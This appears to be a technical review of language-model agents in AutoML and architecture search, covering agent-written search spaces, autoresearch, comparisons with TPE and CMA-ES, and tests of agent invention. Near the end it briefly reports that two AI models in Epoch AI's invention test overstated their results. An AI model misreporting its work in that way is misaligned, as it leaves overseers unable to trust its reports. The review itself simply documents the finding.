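In *Evolving Executable Pipeline Programs for AutoML with Language Models* (Kitharidis, Veenman and colleagues, 2026), the language model also chose the numerical settings. It wrote and revised complete programs for 68 classification tasks on tabular data. The programs had a median of 12 adjustable settings, but the team used the model's default values and ran no conventional search over them. The best version beat AutoGluon, a strong conventional system, on 33 tasks and lost to it on 35. The study doesn't show how much further tuning would have improved the results.

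### Why more options can give a worse result

The agent-written spaces for tabular data contain the original ones, so their best candidate can't be worse, but a search of the larger space can still return a worse candidate than a search of the original. Researchers had already seen this in image recognition, where existing methods gained nothing from a pool of 27 operations. A small example shows how it happens.

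Suppose a space has 1,000 candidates, of which 100 reach an accuracy of 90% and none does better. Twenty random trials have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of finding one of the 100. A language model then adds 9,000 candidates, of which ten reach 92% and the rest are poor. The additions reduce the search-space bias, because the best candidate is now better, but they increase the optimization error, because good candidates are now rarer. Only 110 of the 10,000 reach 90%, and 20 trials have only about a 20% chance of finding one of them. An 86% chance of finding one of the ten best takes 2,000 trials.

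The search strategy can make up for some of this by learning which options are promising. With TPE, the larger space improved LightGBM by 0.8% on average across the 45 datasets. On TabArena, a separate benchmark that uses random search with 200 candidates, the larger space lowered LightGBM's rating by 53 points. The benchmarks differ in other ways too, but Sergazinov and colleagues attribute the loss to random search, which uses its trials less efficiently in a larger space. Combining the predictions of several candidates removed the loss, since varied models tend to make different mistakes.

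More options also make it easier to overfit the validation data, and some options make each trial slower. A typical training run took between 0.9 and 2.4 times as long in the new spaces, depending on the type of model. The team compared the spaces using equal numbers of trials rather than equal computing time.

How finely the model divides a network also affects the result. In some of AgentNAS's runs, the language model wrote the seed as a long list of basic operations. When it made slots directly from this list, evolution ended with an error of 14.8% on CIFARTile, worse than the seed's 11.2%. When the model first grouped the operations into larger modules, the error fell to 8.5%.

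A narrower space isn't always better either, because which settings a restriction removes matters more than how many. In one of the tasks set by Yamada and colleagues, the models chose ranges for tuning a random forest, another classifier made of decision trees. Across all permitted settings, the median score was 0.780. GPT-5 mini narrowed two numerical ranges, which raised the median to 0.824. Gemini 3.1 Pro fixed the number of trees and removed options from two other settings, which raised it only to 0.797.

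### Options taken from existing code

In *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent*, Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues (2026) reversed the division of work. Their system, LLMasTool, takes its options from code that people have written, and the language model only helps to fit them together during the search.

In LLMasTool, a rule-based program reads the source code of four neural network libraries and collects every module, 1,422 in total. A module's arguments, such as the number of channels, become adjustable settings. LLMasTool represents a network as a tree, in which modules contain smaller modules and the settings are the leaves. An edit can change a setting, swap a module, insert or delete one, build a new module from existing ones, or repeat a type of edit that worked earlier.

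The program chooses the type of edit by *Thompson sampling*. For each type, it counts the edits that improved a network (s) and those that didn't (f), and represents its estimate of the success rate by the probability distribution

Beta(1 + s, 1 + f)

The mean of this distribution is (1 + s)/(2 + s + f). The program draws a random number from each distribution and picks the type with the highest draw. Suppose swapping a module has helped in six of ten attempts and inserting one has helped in one of two. The means are 0.58 and 0.50, but the second distribution is much wider because there is less evidence, so insertion still gets the highest draw fairly often and the program keeps collecting data on it. The program also makes some choices completely at random, since the best type of edit may change as the network develops.

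The program uses the same method to decide how much to leave to the language model, the small Qwen3-8B. With some prompts, it requests the model's preferred edit, and with others, an edit that goes against the model's preferences. With a third group, the program makes as many of the choices as it can. The model then fills in whatever is missing so that the new network runs.

Yoshimura and colleagues compared several versions of the search, each producing 100 networks trained for one epoch on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes:

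| How the search produced new networks | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| No search (the starting network) | 24.2% |
| The language model writes the network's code | 28.6% |
| The language model plans each edit to the tree | 33.4% |
| The program plans the edits, choosing types evenly | 36.2% |
| The program may also repeat successful types of edit | 38.9% |
| Thompson sampling chooses the edit and the type of prompt | 40.8% |

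The results improved as the program took over more of the planning. The mined modules were just as important. The full system reached 33.2% when it could use only basic operations and the starting network's modules. All these figures come from very short training, which tends to favour networks that learn quickly.

A second experiment measures search-space bias directly. The NAS-Bench-201 benchmark lists every network in a small space and its accuracy, and the best network reaches 73.5% on CIFAR-100. LLMasTool followed the same training procedure and kept its networks no larger than the benchmark's largest, but could use the mined modules. It reached an average of 76.5% after 100 networks, and 77.8% in a longer run of 500.

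### Who decides what

| Design | People | Language model | Conventional algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentNAS | Set the evaluator, the kinds and maximum number of slots, and the permitted training settings | Writes the seed, the slots and their alternatives | Picks one alternative for each slot and adjusts the learning rate |
| Agent-written spaces for tabular data | Choose the starting models, the modules, the numerical ranges and the standard of evidence | Writes the alternatives for each module | Picks the alternatives and numerical settings for each dataset |
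| LLMasTool | Choose the libraries, the starting network, the kinds of edit and the size limits | Completes each edit during the search | Picks the kind of edit and often the place and the module |

People also wrote the prompts, which influence what the models produce. AgentNAS's prompt instructs the model to include a "do nothing" option in every slot and suggests particular operations for sound and other signals. The program accepts only three optimizers and ignores any other the model proposes. It also supports only three ways of altering the training data, but this limit is looser because the prompt instructs the model to write any others into the network itself.

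The results also depend on what people tell the model about the task. On seven of the 17 tasks, Jeong and colleagues withheld what the data represented. When they revealed it for AddNIST, in which the network has to add up handwritten digits, the error fell from 2.4% to 0.9%. When they revealed it for the chess task, the error rose from 31.4% to 35.3%. According to the logs, the model examined the data less thoroughly after being told they came from chess games.

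LLMasTool's space is open-ended during the search, because modules can contain other modules and the program can keep building new combinations. The other two designs fix the list of options before the conventional search begins, so TPE can't add another way to represent numbers, and evolution can't add an alternative to a slot.

For the Darcy Flow task, three models independently chose the same general type of network, one that works on the frequencies in the data. In the space written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, every alternative for the central layers mixed the channels in the same way, so evolution had no meaningful choice there. Claude Opus 4.6 included a lighter alternative that handled each channel separately. Evolution selected it, and Opus's seed was the only one of the three that the search improved.

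## Does free editing of training code beat a fixed search space?

AgentNAS and the agent-written modules for tabular data both end with a list of options for a conventional algorithm to search. *Autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) had no such list and instead let a coding agent spend a night rewriting a small but complete program for training a language model. In direct comparisons, free editing has clearly won on some goals, but it has not reliably beaten conventional tuning at the original goal of lowering prediction error.

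### One file, five minutes, one score

Three files matter in autoresearch:

- **train.py** contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop. The agent may change anything in it.
- **prepare.py** contains fixed constants, the data preparation and the code that computes the score. The agent may not change it.
- **program.md** contains the agent's instructions in ordinary English. A person writes and revises it.

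Every run trains a model for five minutes on one GPU, whatever the agent has changed, which allows about 12 experiments an hour or 100 overnight. The score is the number of *bits per byte* the model needs to encode held-out text:

score = −log₂(p) / n

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the text and n is the text's length in bytes. A lower score is better. With a score of 0.991, the model could in principle compress a million bytes of text to about 124,000.

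If the score improves, the agent keeps the new version and builds on it. Otherwise it goes back to the old one. Each experiment is saved in Git, a tool for tracking changes to code, and according to *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption*, the agent reads this history when it plans its next step. People still set the evaluator and the length of each run, while the agent chooses the options, their ranges, how to combine them and what to try next.

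The fixed time limit makes very different designs comparable, but it also ties the results to the hardware. A faster GPU gets through more text in five minutes and may favour a different model. Karpathy acknowledges the drawback that people with different machines can't compare their scores.

### AutoML under a new name?

*'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reported on March 17 that Karpathy's agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Together, the 20 changes made a larger model train 11% faster. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, reported a 19% gain after 37 experiments on company data. Neither was a controlled study, so neither shows what a conventional search would have achieved on the same code.

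Some critics said that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML (automated machine learning), which had used loops of automatic experiments for years. Karpathy replied that older neural architecture search was "totally useless by comparison". He said his agent was a language model that could write any code, learn from earlier experiments and use the internet.

Evolutionary architecture search already used the same loop of changing a good candidate, training the result and keeping what works. In *Remember, Don't Re-read*, Jabbarvaziri (2026) says the difference is the search space, which is predefined in classical AutoML but can change when an agent edits code. This slightly overstates the contrast, because AutoML-Zero evolved whole learning algorithms from elementary operations in 2020, and in one of Jabbarvaziri's two experiments, the agent could only adjust the hyperparameters of a standard classifier.

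### Nine methods on the same script

Ferreira and colleagues tested this question in March 2026. Frank Hutter, one of the senior authors, has helped build the AutoML field since its early days, as Hutter, Lindauer and colleagues (2026) recount in *Thank You, and Farewell*. His group also developed SMAC, one of the methods tested.

Eight of the nine methods searched the same 14 settings, and the ninth could rewrite train.py. Each method had three runs with different random seeds. Each run had 24 hours of training time, enough for about 300 trials, and started from Karpathy's version of train.py, which scored about 0.991.

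Four methods were conventional: TPE, CMA-ES, random search and SMAC, a form of Bayesian optimization that predicts scores with many decision trees. Two were versions of LLAMBO, which uses a language model to make these predictions. In the two agent methods, a language model read the results of earlier trials and proposed the next candidate, either as values for the 14 settings or as a new train.py. The last method, Centaur, combined CMA-ES with a language model.

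| Method | Language model | Average best score | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | none | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| **Agent editing code** | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC | none | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | none | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| **Agent editing code** | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
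| **Agent editing code** | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9826 ± 0.0004 | 3% |
| LLAMBO, original design | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9862 ± 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | none | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, second version | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9882 ± 0.0012 | 61% |
| Agent choosing settings | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

The ± figures show how much the three runs varied. The rows in bold are the only ones without a fixed search space.

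Free editing helped Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. It scored 0.9904 when it could only choose settings, barely better than the starting script, and 0.9814 when it could edit the code. But TPE found settings in the same fixed space that scored 0.9768, so the space contained much better candidates than Qwen found. Qwen had hardly explored it. With each setting's full range scaled to 1, Qwen's consecutive proposals were on average only 0.057 apart, compared with 0.413 for TPE.

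Conventional search in the fixed space still matched or beat the agents that edited code. TPE led Opus 4.6, the best of these agents, by 0.0002, far less than the variation between runs, so the two were effectively tied. TPE led Qwen3.5-27B by more, and the conventional methods reached that agent's final score in about a quarter of the time.

All 14 settings are in train.py, so an agent that can edit the code could have entered the values that TPE found. If the agent does worse than TPE, the cause is optimization error, not search-space bias.

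Code editing is also harder for the language model than searching a fixed space. Qwen3.5-0.8B made no real progress when editing code (0.9910), and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model, wrote code that failed in 87% to 94% of trials. In the fixed space, the two models performed about equally well.

### How Centaur combines the two

In Centaur, CMA-ES proposes a candidate for every trial. In 30% of trials, the language model receives this proposal before the run and may replace it. The model also receives the five best configurations, the last 20 trials and the internal state of CMA-ES (the centre, width and shape of its sampling distribution). It nearly always changes the proposal, and CMA-ES learns from the result either way.

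In one trial, CMA-ES proposed a total batch size of 133,143 and full-range attention in every layer, which lets each position in the text draw on all earlier ones. The language model rounded the batch size to 131,072, a power of two. GPUs handle powers of two well, but CMA-ES starts without that information. The language model also switched every layer to short-range attention, which takes less compute, and raised one of the learning rates. The revised configuration got the best score in that run so far.

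It's hard to tell how much this advice contributes. In the same run, the language model supplied 88 of the 275 trials but only six of the 24 improvements, a slightly lower rate than CMA-ES achieved by itself. When Qwen3.5-27B took part in 80% of trials, the average score was 0.9902, much worse than CMA-ES alone. The 0.8B model reached 0.9744 when it took part in only 10%, almost as good as Opus 4.6 at 30%. Each of these variants had only two runs. CMA-ES alone also reached 0.9741 in its best run, but its worst run ended at 0.9829, and Centaur's runs were more consistent.

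Language models do even worse on problems where knowledge of machine learning doesn't help. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (May 2026) covers 48 tasks built from standard mathematical test functions with five variables. After 100 steps, CMA-ES beat the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 39 and 43 tasks, respectively, and Centaur beat them on 40 and 46. The language models fell further behind as the number of steps increased.

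### More runs and newer models

Three runs are too few to separate scores this close together. In May 2026, Ferreira and colleagues added more, for a total of five to eight per method, and included newer Claude models in a live tracker. TPE's average improved slightly to 0.9755, while CMA-ES reached 0.9774. The language models had these averages:

| Language model | Agent choosing settings | Agent editing code | Centaur |
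|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9757 | 0.9753 | 0.9738 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.9752 | 0.9790 | 0.9764 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9764 | 0.9800 | 0.9780 |

Free editing had helped Qwen3.5-27B a good deal, but Opus 4.6 did equally well with or without it. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 did worse when they could edit the code, although with five runs each, only the Opus 4.7 difference is large compared with the variation between runs. The stronger models were already good at choosing settings, so Qwen3.5-27B may have gained from free editing mostly because it searched the fixed space poorly.

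The second finding has stronger support. No agent that edited code was clearly ahead of TPE. Centaur was ahead of TPE with Opus 4.6, but chance alone would produce a lead that large about one time in 18, and Centaur did slightly worse than TPE with the other two models.

The setup may understate what an agent can do when it edits code freely. The language models had no tools and couldn't look up papers, whereas Karpathy's argument relied partly on internet access. The team also switched off extended reasoning in both the Qwen and the Claude models. The time limit, however, favored the language models, because it counted only training and not their own computation.

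Karpathy had already tuned the script well, which probably left few easy improvements for an agent to find in the code. His tuning also left less for TPE to improve, but TPE still lowered the score by about 1.4%. The team used a different type of GPU from Karpathy's, and the best settings for a five-minute run depend on the hardware.

### Letting the agent steer the optimizer

Ferreira and colleagues suggested pairing CMA-ES with an agent that edits code, so that the search space could change during the run. Two projects from the summer of 2026 took a similar approach.

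*Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Sara, a language-model agent that controls a Bayesian optimizer and can accept, change or reject its proposals. During the run, Sara can also narrow the ranges, switch to another rule for picking trials or redefine the goal, but its candidates are still lists of values for numerical settings. The team reported in July that Sara did substantially better than Centaur. They think Centaur makes too little use of its language model, which receives the optimizer's state in a prompt but can't control the optimizer.

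Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Large Discovery Models*, let the list of settings grow. In their August experiment on the autoresearch script, a language model names parts of the code worth tuning, such as the width or a learning rate, and proposes several configurations. A Gaussian process predicts their scores and picks one to train. When progress stalls, the language model adds new settings or redefines existing ones. In the run they describe, the score levelled off, then began to improve again after such a revision.

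With the same coding model, hardware and five-minute runs, this method improved the score 2.4 times as much as Karpathy's original loop. It also kept changes outside the 14 settings, such as a memory for short sequences of text, so access to the code was useful. But the agent did better when a statistical model chose which ideas to test. This fits the small comparison on tabular data, where TPE with agent-written options also beat an autoresearch loop.

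### When the goal is a smaller or faster model

The clearest win for code editing comes from tasks that reward efficiency. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) kept Karpathy's script but replaced the single score with nine efficiency goals, including a smaller model, less training data and faster answers. A candidate only had to stay within limits on other resources and score below 1.05 bits per byte, a threshold slightly worse than the starting program's score on the study's hardware.

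The team tested six systems in which Claude Opus 5 edits the code, along with TPE in a predefined space of hyperparameters. Each search could run up to 100 experiments of ten minutes. TPE came last on all nine goals:

| Goal (lower is better) | Starting program | TPE | Weakest code-editing system | Best code-editing system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (millions) | 50.3 | 26.4 | 17.8 | 13.2 |
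| Training tokens needed (millions) | 399 | 388 | 198 | 152 |
| Optimizer updates needed | 761 | 753 | 377 | 267 |
| Training time needed (seconds) | 600 | 510 | 270 | 210 |
| Computation per token (million operations) | 239 | 100 | 84 | 52 |
| Peak training memory (GiB) | 44.0 | 5.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Memory per user request (KiB) | 33,790 | 17,790 | 489 | 1 |
| Time to generate text (milliseconds) | 465 | 231 | 99 | 50 |
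| Time to answer a long prompt (milliseconds) | 642 | 295 | 181 | 29 |

Chen and colleagues used only one random seed, but most of these gaps are too large to attribute to chance. The largest is in memory per request, the memory a model uses to keep track of the text it is working on. TPE roughly halved it, while the best code-editing system reduced it to a tiny fraction. Settings such as depth can make a model smaller, but a new way of storing earlier text usually requires new code. The fixed space therefore limited what TPE could achieve here, whereas the fixed space in the study by Ferreira and colleagues contained candidates as good as any that the agents wrote.

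A different fixed space might not have lost so badly. TPE's space came from the earlier task of lowering prediction error, and someone who knew the new goals could have added more suitable options. For example, the agents saved parameters by reusing one stored layer eight times. A person could have made the number of distinct layers a setting, but only if they had thought of reusing layers before the search began.

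The language model also made a large difference. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-6 Astra in place of Opus 5, and TPE beat the weakest GPT-6 Astra system on at least five of the nine goals. Some of the GPT-6 Astra systems stopped early, and one used only about 15 of its 100 experiments on average. More elaborate systems weren't always better. A simple search that tried one edit at a time and kept the improvements, much like autoresearch, came second with both models.

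### Longer runs and larger models

A program that leads after ten minutes of training may fall behind within an hour. Chen and colleagues took six programs that agents had found, two for each of three goals, and trained them for 60 minutes. After 30 minutes, all six were ahead of the starting program, which needed much more time, data or updates to reach the same quality. By the end, all six had fallen behind, scoring between 0.9365 and 0.9765 against the starting program's 0.9295 (lower is better). The agents had tuned the programs for short runs. In two of them, the learning rate reached its minimum before 30 minutes, so they improved little after that.

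The ideas the agents found held up better than the programs themselves. The team gave an agent a collection of earlier discoveries and had it search again, this time for the lowest prediction error with an hour of training per model. The resulting program scored 0.9112 with the same number of parameters as the starting program. The team didn't run TPE in this search, so a conventional method might also have improved with the longer runs.

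Evidence from much larger models is thinner. *A-Evolve-Training* (June 2026) describes an agent that edits the code and data for post-training, the stage after a model's initial training, on a 30-billion-parameter model. One of the agent's successful changes was to the mixture of training data, which the paper presents as a change that a search over a fixed grid could not express. That is true of a grid without data weights. People can add these weights to a search space like any other setting, but only after someone recognizes that the mixture is worth tuning.

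## What do agents add to the space during a run?

In a search that edits code, the agent can itself notice that something is worth tuning and make it a hyperparameter. It can also change values without changing the structure, add a known technique from elsewhere, or write a primitive that nobody has used before. Experiments from 2026 include clear cases of agents adding hyperparameters and known techniques. There is less evidence of agents writing new primitives, and it depends a good deal on what counts as new.

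### A setting that did not exist before the run

*Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery* (Suwandi, Yin and Murphy, 2026) describes a system in which one can trace a new hyperparameter from proposal to final value. Its agents write kernels, the formulas a Gaussian process uses to relate one point to another. People usually pick a standard kernel or combine several by adding and multiplying them.

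An agent can't write just any formula, because some sets of relationships are impossible. Suppose a kernel gives three quantities, A, B and C, a variance of 1 each. It also gives A and B a correlation of 0.9, B and C a correlation of 0.9, and A and C a correlation of −0.9. The variance of A − B + C would then be

3 + 2 × (−0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9) = −2.4

and no variance can be negative. Quick numerical tests miss many invalid kernels. Among freely written kernels that passed a test on random inputs, between 22% and 58% failed when the team tried other inputs, depending on the batch.

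The agent therefore writes only one component, and trusted software builds the kernel around it in a way that guarantees a valid result. In one version, the agent writes a transformation T, and the software applies a standard kernel k₀ to the transformed points:

k(x, y) = k₀(T(x), T(y))

In one run, the agent's transformation turned each coordinate u, a number between 0 and 1, into two numbers. The first was a slightly bent copy of u. The second was a fold:

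fold(u) = s · arcsin(sin(πνu)) / π

Here s is a scale factor and ν is the fold frequency. The fold rises until u reaches 1/(2ν) and then falls, so points at equal distances on either side of the peak get the same value. The fold frequency went through these steps:

1. The agent wrote the code, declared ν as a tunable parameter with a range, and gave it a starting value of 1.5. At that value, the fold peaks at u = 0.33.
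2. The software checked that the program ran and produced a valid kernel.
3. A conventional tuner tried the agent's starting values and 63 other combinations, spread across the ranges the agent had declared. In the combination with the best score on the training tasks, ν was 0.975.
4. The software froze the program with these values. The fold now peaks at u = 0.513, close to the middle of the range.

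When the agent wrote the fold, it added the fold frequency as a new dimension to the search, and an algorithm without a language model then searched that dimension. The rules also distinguish such additions from tuning, since a program counts as a revision of an earlier one only if its code has changed, not just its constants.

In the same run, the agent also added a tuning field for the standard kernel's length scale, which sets how quickly the relation between two points fades with distance. The field had no effect because it didn't control that kernel, so the length scale stayed at 0.5 throughout.

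### Did the new kernels help?

Suwandi and colleagues compared several versions of the search, running 12 complete searches with each. They tested the resulting kernels on six families of mathematical functions that the agents had not worked with. The error measure penalizes predictions that are far off or give the wrong degree of certainty.

| What the agents could write | Average error |
|---|---|
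| New components, with access to earlier programs | 0.571 |
| New components, without that access | 0.617 |
| Only combinations of standard kernels, with access to earlier programs | 0.618 |
| Nothing (the best single standard kernel) | 0.612 |

Combining standard kernels was no better than using one of them. Searches that could write new components won 11 of the 12 paired comparisons against searches that could only combine existing ones. The ability to write new components was apparently not enough by itself, because agents that couldn't see earlier programs did no better than the standard kernel. That version of the search also differed in other ways, including how it kept candidates.

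The folded kernel came from a separate search and had an error of 0.601, slightly lower than the standard kernel's. A researcher then reduced the error to 0.567 by giving the bent coordinate and the fold separate kernels and adding the two.

The fold is useful for functions that are roughly symmetric about the middle of their range. On a broader set of 88 problems, the folded kernel beat the standard one on half. It won on 16 of the 20 most symmetric problems, but on only 15 of the 44 in which the team had moved the best point away from the middle. On real datasets, it won four of 16 comparisons. The fold did add a new setting to the space, but its value came largely from the symmetry of the test functions.

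The system also pushed its agents towards novelty. The prompt for these functions ruled out ordinary combinations of standard kernels, and agents had to name the closest known kernel and explain how theirs differed before submitting code. How much the agents added also depended on the model. A group of three open-weight models improved on the best standard kernel by 3% on average, while GPT-6 Astra improved on it by 8.3%. In a later experiment on enzymes, several of GPT-6 Astra's runs produced nothing because its programs exceeded the tuner's limit of 12 tunable parameters.

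### A discovery from a list

Kernel Autoresearch requires its agents to write something new. When agents may also choose existing options, a good result can come from those options or from what the agents wrote. Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, analyzed 10,469 experiments that Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro agents ran over 27 days, and concluded that the agents had made genuine architectural discoveries.

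Their task was to recognize collisions in dashcam videos. Each candidate had a *backbone*, a pretrained model that turns video frames into numbers, and an *encoder*, which relates the frames to one another over time. Li lists all the discrete options:

6 backbones × 5 encoders × 4 pooling methods × 3 loss functions × 4 batch sizes × 3 learning-rate schedules × 5 clip lengths × 5 training lengths = 108,000 combinations

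The winner combined the V-JEPA 2 backbone, the Zipformer encoder and the focal loss function. All three parts are on the list, though Li writes that no human had proposed this configuration, which may be true of the combination. There are only 30 pairs of backbone and encoder, so 50 random draws would have about an 82% chance (1 − (29/30)^50) of including the winning pair. Li also ran a random search of 172 candidates, and its top results all used V-JEPA 2.

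Li's main evidence is that architecture explains 94% of the variance in the scores. This statistic is

η² = variation between architectures / total variation

The share of variance a choice explains measures how much its options differ, regardless of where they came from. Suppose a fixed list contains two backbones whose average scores are 0.55 and 0.90, and the other settings move each score up or down by 0.02. If each backbone appears in half the experiments, the variance between them is 0.175² = 0.0306 and the variance within each is 0.02² = 0.0004. The backbone then explains about 99% of the variance, although nobody has added anything to the list.

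A random procedure, not an agent, chose the 31 candidates in Li's second dataset. Architecture explained 75% of the variance there, and Li took this as confirmation that the agents make real discoveries, but a test without agents can't confirm that.

The 94% also depends on how often the agents tried each architecture. When Li drew ten experiments from each, the figure fell to 50%. Among experiments that used V-JEPA 2, the choice of encoder explained only 3.5%, so the choice of pretrained model mattered most.

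Some of the other numbers are hard to interpret. The score is average precision, which is 1 when a model ranks every real collision above every other video. Li gives 0.9245 as the best result of the whole campaign, but reports about 0.985 for the agents in the comparison with random search, and doesn't explain the difference. Random search reached 0.965 after 50 experiments, the same number as the agents. But the agents had a head start, because Li began counting after the last of four bug fixes, when they had already seen the results of thousands of experiments.

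Two of the bugs made the space smaller than the list suggests, because for part of the campaign the code ignored the chosen loss function and used the same pooling method whatever the agents selected. Li appears to be connected to Orze, the software that ran the experiments, since the paper's contact address is a Hotmail account named after the project's website, orze.ai.

The agents went outside the initial design space at least once. After the bug fixes, they joined the outputs of three backbones and produced more than 50 variants of this idea. The best variant came tenth, with a score of 0.9010.

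The agents may have added more than that. In the first ten days they tried the EVA02 backbone, which isn't on the list, and they used V-JEPA 2 only after that period. Li doesn't say whether people or agents introduced V-JEPA 2. If the agents did, they added a known model that proved decisive. A record of who proposed it would be much better evidence of discovery than the share of variance.

### Agents that stay with familiar settings

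The way people describe a task can affect whether agents look beyond standard settings. In *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems*, Min, Uzunalioglu and Trabelsi (2026) gave agents a retrieval problem from the telecom industry. Given a fault report, the system has to find documents about the same fault. The agents could change the model, how the system represents documents, and how it builds training examples.

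Without further guidance, the agents mostly adjusted standard hyperparameters such as the learning rate and the number of training epochs. Min and colleagues therefore turned decisions about documents and training examples into named variables in the code. This led the agents to consider a wider range of changes, but they mainly switched between options people had defined and seldom wrote new ones.

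In some runs, the instructions also described three techniques from the company's best system: generating extra training data, combining several models, and adding a step that reorders the first results (re-ranking). No agent tried any of them. Min and colleagues could have made these techniques variables too, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of asking the agents to discover a system.

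The agents still did well with the choices they had. Their best system put a relevant document first for 34.3% of queries, compared with 20.0% for a human-trained model of the same type and 38.0% for the company's best system. The winning run doubled the share of one kind of training example and let the model read longer passages.

The study covers only eight runs, which differed in several ways at once, so it can't show what caused the agents' caution. The runs used Claude Sonnet 5, Cursor Composer 2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, and Min and colleagues acknowledge that stronger agents may behave differently.

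Something similar happened in three kernel searches by Suwandi and colleagues, in which agents could also submit kernels outside the prescribed forms. All 35 accepted programs still used the prescribed forms. The prompt described those forms in more detail than the free option, which may have steered the agents towards them.

### Known techniques in new places

*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) found more variety. Each agent had a specialty, such as architecture, data or optimization, and all of them shared a record of earlier trials. Once a run had started, people did not choose or repair any experiments.

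| Task | Trials | Improvements kept | Result | Main changes in the final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf: predict text with a program and model under 16 MB | 900 | 36 | 1.0810 to 1.0722 bits per byte | Attention gates, an extra loss term, adjusted compression |
| NanoChat-D12: train a small language model in a fixed time | 200 | 5 | Benchmark score from 0.162 to 0.224 | Faster attention, more training text, an output bias |
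| CIFAR-10: reach 96% accuracy quickly | 97 | 4 | 26.4 to 25.1 seconds | Fewer validation checks, a shorter schedule, a higher learning rate |

The CIFAR-10 result came almost entirely from removing work and adjusting settings, while the other two programs gained new parts. Across the three tasks, 157 of the 1,197 trials (13%) were architecture edits. This count includes failed trials but leaves out structural changes by agents with other specialties, so it is a conservative estimate of how often agents tried to change the structure.

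In NanoChat-D12, a code change made much higher values of an existing setting practical. An agent noticed that some attention layers were using a slow routine, and changed the attention pattern so that all 12 could use a faster one. Later trials used the time saved in each run to train on more text, raising the setting that controls the amount from 12 to 100 and then 130. The extra text produced the largest single gain. With the slower code, such high values would not have fitted into the time limit, so an ordinary tuner that could change the setting but not the attention code would have had little reason to favor them.

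Ning and colleagues concluded that the agents combined and transferred known techniques but proposed nothing as new as the original Transformer. The instructions encouraged this to some extent. Those for Parameter Golf directed agents to use web search as their main research tool for difficult design questions.

Dividing the agents into specialties seems to have widened the range of proposals. Ning and colleagues grouped the first 200 proposals by their wording and calculated an effective number of distinct ideas, giving less weight to groups with few proposals. Ten specialists produced about 135 distinct ideas, while ten agents with identical instructions produced 41. Their results differed much less, with the specialists reaching 1.0731 bits per byte and the identical agents 1.0745. The shared record mattered more. Specialists who could see it found 16 improvements in 200 trials, while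 those who couldn't found three.

An agent can add a technique that is new to the search but already established in some field. In the enzyme experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to write a kernel for predicting reaction rates. The prompt listed the measured quantities, such as the concentration of the substrate (the substance the enzyme converts), but not the equations that relate them. The selected kernel contained ten curves for the response to substrate concentration. Its error was almost half that of a well-tuned standard kernel, and it beat that kernel on all five reaction mechanisms held out from the search.

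Such curves are familiar in biochemistry, so the agent may have taken them from what it had read. It could also have arrived at them through repeated scoring on the data. Suwandi and colleagues suggest replacing the variable names with arbitrary labels to see whether the advantage disappears, but they have not yet tried this.

### Have agents invented new primitives?

Some claims of novelty rest on a weak test. Khalid, Ignatov and Timofte (2026), in *From Memorization to Creativity*, had a language model write image classifiers over 22 rounds, and after each round trained it further on its best new designs. They report 455 unique architectures that were absent from the original collection. To decide whether a design was new, their program split its code into short overlapping fragments and compared them with those of earlier designs:

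J = fragments in both programs / fragments in at least one of them

The program rejected a design if J, the number of fragments it shared with an earlier design divided by the number of distinct fragments in the two, was above about 0.9. If two designs have 100 fragments each and share 94, J is 94/106, or 0.89, so the second counts as new. The prompt allowed only standard operations such as convolutions and pooling, so the model was arranging existing primitives. Khalid and colleagues trained each network for one epoch and do not claim that any of them would beat hand-designed networks after full training.

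*An apple picking model for AI R&D*, an essay on LessWrong, describes a more impressive example, in which an AI system optimized a graphics-chip routine used in AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures. The result was over 15% better than the best human versions. The engineers who set the task thought the system's strategy was similar to that of the best human programmers, but better executed.

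The essay contrasts results like this with deeper contributions by people, including the Muon optimizer. Muon came from original research and cut training time by 21% in a public contest to train a small language model. Other researchers now use it as a building block in their own designs.

The most direct way to test invention is to require a method that the model can't have read about. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarizes such a test by the research organization Epoch AI. The AI models had to come up with a technique of their own that improved performance as much as a recent human invention, a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They could spend thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments.

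GPT-5.6 Sol made the best attempt, achieving 15% of the human method's gain, while Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, according to the full report (Owen, 2026). Both models overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They had also already been exposed to the human method, so their results are not a clean test of invention. As new models are trained on more recent papers, any test of this kind will have the same problem.

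The essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also lists creativity and judgment among the current weaknesses of research agents, and suggests that more targeted training might help. But Epoch AI's test scores how well models' methods perform against one successful human method, not how original they are, so a model could invent something new and still score close to zero. By contrast, the folded kernel, which is not a sum or product of standard kernels, did about as well as the standard one on a broad set of problems.

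## What stays fixed when a system rewrites its own search procedure?

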